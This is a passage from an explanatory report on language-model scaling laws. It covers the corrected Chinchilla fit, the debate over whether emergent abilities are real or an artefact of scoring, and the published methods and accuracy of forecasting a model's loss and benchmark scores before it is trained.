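| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Predicted loss, Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Predicted loss, Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The published constants fitted the recovered data badly, for two reasons. First, DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The formula raises the number of tokens to the power β, so for 100 billion tokens the rounding makes the data penalty 13% too large. Second, DeepMind's fitting software stopped too early. It adjusted the constants in small steps until the error stopped improving, but it used the average error over all runs instead of the total, and the numbers were so small that it stopped before finding the best fit.

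Early stopping also explained why the paper's range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. The published formula also implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla and its two other methods supported that figure. The corrected fit gives about 20, which strengthens the paper's main advice.

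The correction matters more for estimating how much further loss can fall. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above the lowest loss any model could reach according to the published constants, but only 0.16 above it according to the corrected ones. Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher also shrinks by about half, to 0.03. Other researchers had already used the published constants in theories of why scaling laws exist and in calculations of how to divide compute between training a model and running it.

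As outsiders working from one chart, Besiroglu and colleagues could test whether the formula fitted the points, whether the stated precision was possible and whether the three methods agreed. They couldn't check that DeepMind had measured the losses correctly, see the runs missing from their reconstruction or explain why the five unusual runs had done so badly. They found the unrounded β only because DeepMind had left it in a comment in the paper's source file, and the original team told them why the software had stopped early. The errors went uncorrected for about two years in one of the field's best-known papers. If DeepMind had published only the final formula, outsiders might still have noticed the odd precision and the conflict over tokens per parameter, but they would have had no data for refitting it.

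### Do small experiments still predict large ones?

Recent results are mixed. Much depends on how carefully researchers tune the small models and how far they extend the curve.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that scaling laws hold even among tiny models, but are easy to miss. Working at Meta and New York University, they fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings (such as the learning rate) for each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and they needed 256 to predict the larger models accurately. Small models are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. But small models also need far less compute.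 By the team's figures, one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

Extrapolating further is riskier. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with separate samples of 128 runs and got curves that agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes. Far from the data, the prediction depends mostly on the floor, E, and small models are so far above it that their losses are little help in estimating it. The usual error bars don't reflect this risk. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, intervals that should have contained the loss 95% of the time did so only 61% of the time beyond the fitted range.

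A scaling law's error also has to be small compared with the difference it is used to judge. Gopher's and Chinchilla's predicted losses differ by about 3%. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a law fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters predicted the losses of models of 60 to 600 million with a typical error of about 8%. The paper describes this as clean transfer, which may be fair for a formula that also has to cover repeated training data, but an error that size could hide the whole difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. *Skaling* (2026) reduces the error by changing how the size and data terms combine. On one large set of runs, it cut the error by about two-thirds for models larger than those in the fit, but barely reduced it for the most distant predictions.

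The best public result comes from Marin, an open project whose Delphi series spans training runs of 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes how the team registered a forecast for its largest model, with 25 billion parameters, before seeing the result. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run itself and came within 0.2% of the final loss. This was only one target, and the team trained it with the same recipe and data mixture as the small models, the conditions in which a scaling law works best. Even so, a forecast this accurate can guide most choices about model size and data.

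*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers remove the larger runs from a related set of fits, for a later and shorter stage of training. The predictions get worse without the largest of the small runs, and the fit breaks down as more are removed. An outsider who can pay only for the cheapest runs may therefore end up with no usable scaling law.

Changing the data is harder to study this way. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they trained on the same data. When the data changes, a lower loss may no longer mean a more capable model. Their method can therefore compare two architectures, but it can't reliably predict which of two data mixtures will produce the better large model. Developers routinely test data mixtures on small models, as the Olmo team did, and a company with larger trial runs doesn't have to extrapolate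 as far.

### What is still public

Marin has released the whole Delphi series of models, including the checkpoints, software that rebuilds the training data from public sources, and the numbers behind its charts, so nobody has to estimate losses from the plotted points. But its largest run used about a sixth of Chinchilla's compute and about one five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Meta's researchers still publish on scaling, though the largest model in their study with New York University had 268 million parameters. For frontier models, outsiders mostly get results without the series of models behind them, such as OpenAI's reported forecasts for GPT-4 and the loss figures it has since disclosed.

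Outsiders have found a partial substitute for training their own models, which is to study models that others have already trained. Ruan and colleagues built scaling laws from about 100 public models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the benchmark score that only the top 2% of finished models exceed, then checked whether the estimate held for models released later. It held to within two percentage points on four of six benchmarks. In mathematics, newer models kept beating the limit estimated from older models at the same compute, probably because training methods had improved.

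This is useful to someone who wants to know what score a model can reach with a given compute budget. It doesn't replace a developer's own series of models, because the models it compares differ in data, architecture and post-training as well as size. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that compute alone explains the scores.

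## Emergent abilities: the reported jumps and the dispute over them

OpenAI's power law for model size predicts that going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 18%. OpenAI trained GPT-3 at both sizes, and the larger model added four-digit numbers correctly about a quarter of the time, while the smaller one almost never did. The loss curve doesn't show where this change happens. Researchers call such abilities emergent, and they disagree about whether these jumps in ability are real. If new abilities do appear without warning, only the company that trains the larger model can discover them before release, and even that company may not expect them.

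### Three claims in one definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. The definition can therefore involve three claims: the ability is new, the jump is sharp, and the jump was not predictable.

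Each can hold without the others. A model that already solves 40% of a set of problems may suddenly reach 90%, which is a sharp jump in an ability it already had. An ability can also be new and arrive gradually. In OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), people tried to tell short news articles written by GPT-3 models of different sizes from real ones. They were right 76% of the time with the smallest model, 60% with a model of 6.7 billion parameters, 55% with 13 billion and 52% with 175 billion. Guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy went up and down somewhat among the smaller models, but it did not drop suddenly at any size.

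A jump can be both sharp and predictable. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval task for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Solving the task at a given difficulty requires a minimum number of layers, so anyone who knows the difficulty can work out in advance which models have too few.

Outside AI, emergence often means only the first claim. In *Emergence*, a physicist's review of the idea across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) takes novelty as the defining feature. Wetness, for example, is a property of water but not of a single water molecule. McKenzie notes that nobody has established whether a property that is new in this sense must also be discontinuous or unpredictable.

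### What developers found in their own models

Outsiders could not run most of the models behind the early evidence. They read about the jumps in developers' papers.

GPT-3's arithmetic was one of the first examples of an emergent ability. *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that the largest model, given a few solved examples in the prompt, got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.4% of three-digit ones, 25.5% of four-digit ones and 9.3% of five-digit ones. Without examples, the scores were 76.9%, 34.2%, 4.0% and 0.65%. The weights were the same in both tests, so whether a model has an ability depends partly on how the tester prompts it.

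Google DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) provides a cleaner test of scale, because its six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, were all trained on 300 billion tokens from the same data. DeepMind compared the largest, Gopher, with the best of the smaller ones, which had at most 7.1 billion parameters, on 152 tasks. Gopher did no better on 16 tasks, up to 25% better in relative terms on 57, and more than 25% better on 79.

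Scale helped most with medicine, science, the social sciences and the humanities. On a BIG-bench task that asks the model to name figures of speech, accuracy rose from 16.8% at 7.1 billion parameters to 52.7% for Gopher, which has 280 billion. On the school reading test RACE-h, models with 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters scored 27.2%, 26.0% and 30.6%, barely above the 25% that guessing gives, while Gopher scored 71.6%. Gopher also reached an average of 60.0% on MMLU sooner than forecasters had expected. In September 2021, 73 competitive forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best system would reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023.

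Scale helped much less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense, though for common sense this was largely because the smaller models already did well. Gopher did worse than smaller models on abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. In fact-checking, larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at telling false claims from claims the evidence couldn't settle. DeepMind took this as a sign that scale had improved the models' factual knowledge but not their understanding of misinformation. It also thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematics and logic. That was a reasonable reading of the results, and later progress in mathematics doesn't refute it, because developers changed much more than scale. Olmo 3.1 Think, for example, has about a ninth of Gopher's parameters and scored highly on competition problems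 after extensive reinforcement learning.

Hundreds of researchers contributed more than 200 tasks to BIG-bench, and Google ran many of them on internal models that the contributors couldn't use. Wei and colleagues later sorted 210 of the tasks by how scores changed with model size. They used results from GPT-3 and two families of Google models, LaMDA (up to 137 billion parameters) and PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion).

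| How scores changed with model size | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 |
| Near chance until a large GPT-3 or LaMDA model | 25 |
| Near chance until a PaLM model | 42 |
| Near chance for every model | 45 |
| Above chance, but unrelated to size | 27 |
| Got worse | 5 |
| Too little data, or hard to classify | 8 |

By this count, 67 of the 210 tasks (32%) showed a jump, and 42 of those jumps (20% of all tasks) came with PaLM. Two members of the team classified the tasks by eye, since any fixed rule for "near chance" would also have been a judgment. They found no clear pattern in which tasks jumped. A relatively low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks did, although some of the first examples had come from arithmetic.

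The PaLM figure overstates the effect of size. On 14 of the 42 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. PaLM 62B had also used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that the reasons may be better data, with more code and more languages, and changes to the architecture, such as splitting numbers into single digits. Nobody tested these explanations one at a time because the training runs would have cost too much, and only Google could have run them on PaLM.

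Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is the best example of a wrong prediction. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when given one example. OpenAI suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM 540B, trained with about nine times the compute of PaLM 62B, later beat chance without that change.

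### How sharp were the jumps?

A jump in score between two models shows only that the score rose somewhere between them. Developers often trained one very large model and several much smaller ones, which left wide gaps in scale. Readers can calculate the size of these gaps from the training figures that Wei and colleagues list.

| Task | Last model before the jump | First model after it | Increase in training compute |
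|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2 times |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | 14 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 62 billion | PaLM, 540 billion | 9 times |
| MMLU | Gopher, 7.1 billion | Gopher, 280 billion | 43 times |

A score that rises from 25% to 60% over a 43-fold increase in compute might have risen steadily. DeepMind had no Gopher model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters with which to check this. The three-digit arithmetic result is much stronger evidence of a sharp jump, because the two models differ only twofold in compute. But the scoring method matters most on tasks like arithmetic.

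### The scoring objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the researcher's choice of score creates many of the jumps. They were challenging the claim that abilities appear sharply and unpredictably, the two properties they treat as defining emergence. Their argument is compatible with large models being able to do things that small ones practically cannot.

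Suppose a test asks a model for a five-digit answer and marks it correct only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5.

| Probability of getting a digit right | Exact answers | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
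| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

As a model gets better at addition, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the share of exactly correct answers stays close to zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt. If the answers have five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability 0.3, it has about a 78% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions and appearing unable to add at all.

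Multiple-choice tests can also turn a gradual change into a jump. The usual score gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, and no credit otherwise. The score on a question therefore goes from 0 to 1 when a small shift in probability moves the correct option from second place to first.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 because OpenAI sold access to four sizes of it: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They collected the models' answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they gave credit only for exact answers, scores showed the familiar jump with model size. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens needed to be changed, added or deleted to correct them, scores improved smoothly. After they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest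 model gave more exact answers than chance would explain.

This is good evidence that the exact-answer score exaggerates the jump in arithmetic. It is weaker evidence of a smooth curve, because the team tested no models between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. The team also says the independence assumption is only approximate. If digit errors were independent, GPT-3's 80.4% on three-digit addition would imply about 93% accuracy per digit and therefore about 70% on five-digit addition, but it scored 9.3%. Accuracy per digit evidently fell on longer sums, although GPT-3's tokens don't correspond neatly to digits.

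The team couldn't query Google's PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so it relied on published results. It found that over 92% of the jumps claimed on BIG-bench tasks appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those scores. For LaMDA, the BIG-bench project had made the models' outputs available, so the team could rescore them. It took multiple-choice tasks with apparent jumps and applied the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the model gave to the options, and the jumps disappeared.

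The team also produced artificial jumps in small image models by choosing a strict enough score, such as one that gives credit only when a model classifies several images in a row correctly. It warned that some jumps may be flukes, because 220 tasks, about 40 scores and 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations to search.

Schaeffer put the conclusion more strongly in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric. The paper itself says nothing in it shows that language models can't have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of them.

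### What the objection leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. They rescored three BIG-bench tasks with measures that give partial credit for nearly correct answers, and still saw jumps. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that two common measures of this kind, BLEU and ROUGE, also rise steeply when a model's error rate falls slightly, so partial credit doesn't by itself make a score smooth.

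Multiple-choice tests provide a stronger reply. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, tracks model checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of exams in Chinese. It plots accuracy against pretraining loss, along with two continuous scores, the probability given to the correct answer and the Brier score. All three stay flat until the loss falls below a certain value, and then improve.

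The probability of the correct answer is especially informative, because the Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. For one question, the Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, counted as 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 1 scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores half that, 0.75, even though neither model's probabilities depend on which option is correct. The average probability of the correct answer is 0.25 for both.

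On three classification tasks from BIG-bench, Wei and colleagues found that loss improved with model size while accuracy stayed near chance. Larger models gave less extreme probabilities, so their scores for right and wrong answers moved together. The two scores separated only at a certain size, and accuracy then rose. Part of the smooth Brier improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in LaMDA could therefore have come from less extreme guesses, with real knowledge of the answers appearing only in larger models.

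The loss threshold is also limited as evidence. A bend that looks sharp on a graph of score against loss covers a wide range of compute. Under OpenAI's power law, lowering the loss from 2.3 to 2.2 takes about 2.4 times the compute. The threshold may also depend partly on the exam format, since a model could have learned some of the answers but not how to choose between lettered options. Even so, replacing accuracy with a continuous score doesn't remove the bend, which rules out the simplest version of the scoring objection for these exams.

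Another reply is that users need the whole answer to be right. An accountant has no use for a total with four correct digits out of five, and a program with one bad line may not run. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under an all-or-nothing score but grows steadily under a finer one. The jump in exact answers matters because it shows when a model becomes useful, or dangerous, at a task. But someone who records only exact answers will get little warning of the jump, because it is the number of wrong digits that shows whether the model is getting close. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the best score depends on what people care about, and knew of no study of whether human judgment has thresholds of its own.

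### When larger models first do worse

Some scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. If a score recovers at still larger sizes, the curve is U-shaped. Both make extrapolation difficult, because the trend among small models points in the wrong direction.

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3 became more likely to repeat human falsehoods as it grew, and scale also appeared to hurt GPT-2 and two other model families. A plausible reason is that models that predict internet text better also reproduce its popular errors better. But on a multiple-choice version, Gopher improved between 1.4 billion and 280 billion parameters, and the largest model was the first to do significantly better than guessing. These results don't form a clean U-shape, because the model families differ in their training data and took different versions of the test. The test also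 favors questions that GPT-3 got wrong, which biases it against that family.

In the BIG-bench classification, performance on five tasks got steadily worse as models got larger. Four of the tasks tested social bias and one was about recommending films. Gopher did worse than a smaller model on Temporal Sequences, a task about the order of events, but PaLM later scored above chance on it. Gopher's lower score may have been noise, since other models were also near chance.

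The clearest reversal came when Google fine-tuned models on many tasks written as instructions, hoping they would learn to follow instructions for new tasks. According to Wei and colleagues, this worsened models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but improved the model with 68 billion. A group that could afford only the smaller models would have concluded that the method was harmful. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out intermediate steps, also helped only models of about this size.

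Both thresholds were temporary. Other researchers soon got a similar instruction-following effect in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and people preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of much larger models. Many outsiders could now afford to study an ability that at first only a large developer could study.

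### Newer evidence

The arithmetic threshold has moved in the same way. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tests base models with no special training in arithmetic. On simple addition, Llama 3 8B scored 100%, Olmo 2 7B scored 99% and Gemma 2 9B scored 98.5%. In 2020, GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters to do noticeably better than zero on three-digit problems. The two sets of problems aren't identical, and newer small models train on far more text, so they may take more compute to train than older, larger ones. Still, it makes little sense to name one size at which language models learn to add.

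Later work on small models has given better support to the claim that abilities emerge sharply. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models that differ only in their random seed, which sets details such as the initial weights. In one experiment, models trained on addition were tested on longer numbers than they were trained on, and the results formed two groups, one of successes and one of failures. To check whether the exact-answer score had caused this split, the researchers used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and still found two groups.

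This suggests that a jump may also arise because a larger model is more likely to end up in the successful group. If a developer trains one model at each size, the score will appear to jump at the first lucky run, even if the odds of success rise gradually. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment by other researchers in which changing one initial weight by about one ten-billionth had as much effect as starting again from new random weights. Repeating the runs at each size would show how much of a result was luck, but this is easy only with tiny models, and frontier developers can rarely afford it with large ones.

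*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point. This agreement makes a scoring artefact less likely. However, none of these measures tests an ability, and results from small models may not hold for large ones.

Havlík, a philosopher, thinks the argument about scores misses the point. He holds that abilities are emergent because they come from many simple units working together, and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of the units alone. This view is close to McKenzie's idea of novelty and may well be right, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether the next model will show a jump, or when.

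### Which of the claims survives

The claim that larger models gain new abilities still holds. On RACE-h and MMLU, smaller models did little better than guessing, while larger models from the same families answered most questions correctly. For the exams, the checkpoint results show the same change in the probability of the correct answer, so it isn't an effect of the scoring. But the abilities are new only in practice, since small GPT-3 models did occasionally get sums right, and only for a particular way of building and prompting models, since later, smaller models gained many of the same abilities.

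Only some of the reported jumps are known to be sharp. Much of the apparent jump in GPT-3's arithmetic came from scoring that accepted only exact answers. On MMLU and C-Eval, the performance curve does bend at a certain loss, and the addition experiments show a real split between models that learned the task and models that didn't. For most of the 67 BIG-bench jumps, nobody has published enough intermediate models, or enough repeated runs, to tell whether the jump is sharp.

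Unpredictability is the weakest of the three as a claim about the models themselves. OpenAI misjudged what Word in Context required, and extrapolating near-chance scores would have missed dozens of jumps on BIG-bench. But those failures depended on which scores people had looked at. Schaeffer and colleagues found smoother measures that could have been used to anticipate jumps, but they found them only after the larger models existed. Similarly, a loss threshold is useful for prediction only once some model has crossed it. To show that a jump was predictable, someone has to forecast it before the larger model is trained, and usually only the developer has the small training runs needed to do that.

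## Forecasting what a model will be able to do before it is trained

A developer about to spend months on a training run would like to know what the finished model will be able to do. A scaling law predicts the loss, but not whether the model will pass a bar exam or write working code. The best-known attempt to predict both loss and ability is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes forecasts of GPT-4's final loss and its success at writing short programs.

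### GPT-4's two forecasts

To forecast the loss, OpenAI trained smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, none with more than one ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted this curve to their losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are fitted constants. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run. It measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, and reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

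The second forecast used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. If a model attempts a problem many times, its pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems:

−average(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The constants α and k are positive. The left side works like a loss, in that it is zero if every attempt succeeds and grows as success gets rarer. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by the same proportion. Suppose it is 3 for a small model and 2 for a model with ten times the compute. The formula then gives 1.33 at 100 times the small model's compute and 0.89 at 1,000 times. These four values correspond to geometric average pass rates of 5%, 14%, 26% and 41%.

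Taking the logarithm of the pass rate makes very weak models useful for forecasting. A rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so progress is visible long before the model performs well. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would be most interesting.

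OpenAI sorted the remaining problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before the run began. The predictions were based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The report plots the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

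OpenAI admitted that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was worth making given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among smaller models, performance on this task had fallen as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The report also gives more than thirty exam results for GPT-4 without forecasting any of them, and nobody could have worked out from a forecast of the loss which exams would improve. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score on a simulated bar exam rose from around the 10th percentile to around the 90th, while the grade in AP English Literature stayed at 2 out of 5.

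Outsiders can check little of this. The charts show each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much any model used. Readers also don't have the code on which OpenAI measured the loss, and the report gives no numerical error for either forecast.

### From loss to a test score

On many tests, small models do no better than chance, so their scores don't show a trend. Developers can instead forecast a loss first and then convert it into a score. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company did this for its 405-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren.

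1. From compute to loss: Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations. For each compute budget, it found the model size with the lowest loss. It then measured the loss of these best models on the correct answers to the test and fitted a straight line relating that loss to training compute.
2. From loss to score: Meta fitted an S-shaped curve relating the loss on correct answers to the share of questions the model got right. The small models covered only the lower part of the curve, so Meta added its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute.

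Meta could then use the line to predict the new model's loss at 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the curve to convert that loss into a score. Meta calls the forecast quite accurate and says it only slightly underestimated the result, but doesn't give the size of the error in the text.

The first step uses the loss on the test's own answers because models with the same loss on general text can differ in what they can do. The second step can still go wrong because a small error in the loss may cause a large error in the score. For example, if the score is 1 / (1 + e^(10 × (loss − 1))), a model with a loss of 1.00 would score 50%, and one with a loss of 0.95 would score 62%. Near the top of the curve, the same drop in loss, from 0.55 to 0.50, would raise the score only from 98.9% to 99.3%.

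ARC Challenge was a fairly easy benchmark to forecast. The finished Llama 3 model scored 96.9%, and GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% a year earlier, so any forecast near the top of the curve would have been close. A test on which the new model scored 50% would have been a much better check of the method.

The second step also needs some models that already do reasonably well on the task. Meta used Llama 2, and the Marin project used other organisations' models for its Delphi series because its own small models performed at chance. If no existing model can do a task, there is no data for fitting the upper part of the curve.

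### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced a further problem with multiple-choice tests to the wrong answers. The correct option has to be more probable than every wrong one, so forecasting its probability alone is not enough to predict the score.

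Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If it divides the remaining 0.6 equally among three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model is right. If it gives 0.5 to one wrong option, the model is wrong, even though the correct option still has a probability of 0.4.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models, with at most 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the models' results correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they measured the probability of the correct answer among everything the model might write. The share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40% when they measured the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong ones. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

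The team's 2023 work on emergent abilities had used the Brier score, which is smoother than accuracy, to remove apparent jumps. But like accuracy, the Brier score depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Including those options had already weakened the relationship between scores and compute, and using the Brier score instead of accuracy recovered little of what was lost.

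Using more questions doesn't solve the problem either. If a model moves probability from one wrong option to another, its answer changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct option. These changes don't cancel out over many questions, and the average probability of wrong answers is little help in predicting any single question. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately. Larger models tend to give more probability to both correct and incorrect options, but the probability of the incorrect ones varies by several orders of magnitude, so it isn't clear that this could work.

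### Forecasting from public models

A forecast based on public models has to allow for the fact that developers get different results from the same amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues deal with this by putting a measure of general ability between compute and the score they want to predict:

- ability = θ × log(training compute) + ν
- log-odds of an error on a harder task = β × ability + α

The constants θ and ν differ between model families, while β and α are the same for all families. Ruan and colleagues estimated ability from the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on common benchmarks. A single combination of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three combinations together accounted for about 97%. The three roughly correspond to general ability, reasoning and programming. Within each family, the first combination rose almost linearly with the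 logarithm of compute.

Ruan and colleagues say this approach uses models weaker than GPT-3.5 to precisely predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which involve several steps and actions. But GPT-4's training compute is secret, so the prediction relies on GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks. Outsiders can therefore predict one test result from others once a model exists. Forecasting a model's performance before it is trained also requires the first equation, and only the developer of a closed model family knows the compute figures needed to fit that equation.

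Predictions also get worse when a formula fitted to one model family is applied to another. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula to twelve versions of Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The formula uses training compute and the length of the prompt, which was filled with worked examples. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained with about five times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, the errors were 0.2 points in arithmetic, 3.1 in common sense and 2.5 in translation. For four models from other families, most errors were below 7 points, but Google's Gemma 2 2B did 26 points better at common sense than the formula predicted.

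Zhang and colleagues predict the limit that only the top 2% of models exceed, not the scores of individual models. At 10^24 operations, they put this limit at 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH. When they applied estimates from one period to models released in the next, the predicted share of models below the limit was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a rule that ignored compute. These are errors in the share of models, not in test scores, so they don't mean the predicted scores were accurate to within 2.2 points. Zhang and colleagues also tested only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so the results don't show whether the limits hold for larger models.

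### Getting a signal from weak models

None of this helps much if every available model scores near zero. One solution is to make the task easier. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) explains how Snell and colleagues (2024) did this by fine-tuning models on varying amounts of data from the task and fitting a law that includes the amount as a variable. The extra training can raise weak models' scores above zero and give the researcher a trend to extrapolate. The researcher then sets the amount of task data in the law to zero to forecast how a larger model will score without fine-tuning. Outsiders can do this with an open-weight model family, although they have to fine-tune each model several times.

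Van Adrichem and colleagues get a similar effect from hints. They show the model the beginning of a correct solution, show it the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence which tokens it chooses. In its simplest form, their formula is:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₁ × log(training compute) + β₂ × amount of help + β₃

A hint therefore has the same effect as a certain increase in compute. The researchers fit the formula to small models given many levels of help, then set the help to zero and the compute to that of the large model. The full formula also includes a minimum and a maximum score.

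They tested it by forecasting Delphi models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, every Delphi model trained with less than 10^22 operations scored 2% or less. With help from a stronger model, the team used only models trained with at most 10^20 operations to forecast the 10^23-operation model's score to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models missed by 13 points, and adding models of up to 10^22 operations reduced the error only to 12.

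Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median forecast error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. Van Adrichem and colleagues left out cases where every model scored above zero or every model scored zero, so the comparison favours a method designed for weak models. The method also requires correct worked solutions. On Delphi, the average error over nine forecasts was 3.3 points when the team trained several copies of most small models from different random starting points, but 10.2 points with only the original copies. An outsider with one public copy of each size would have had a much less reliable forecast.

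In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give the model an expert's solution instead of asking it to produce one. They record the probability the model assigns to each next token, that token's rank among the alternatives, and how uncertain the model is. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step.

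The team combined 80 such measures to rank 18 models on six difficult benchmarks. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual order, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on ordinary web text. General loss can therefore be a poor guide when models come from different developers. But a correct ranking doesn't predict how high the best model will score, and the method only works for models that already exist. Patel and colleagues also used early checkpoints to predict accuracy later in the same training run, over an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of other methods. For a frontier model, normally only the developer has those checkpoints.

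### How far the forecasts reached

The table compares the published forecasts by the gap in training compute between the model being forecast and the largest model used in the fit.

| Forecast | Gap in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | At least 10,000 times | No figure given |
| GPT-4's coding success | At least 1,000 times | No figure given |
| Llama 3's score on ARC Challenge | About 3,800 times in the first step, 50 in the second | No figure given |
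| Delphi's loss | 300 times | 0.2% |
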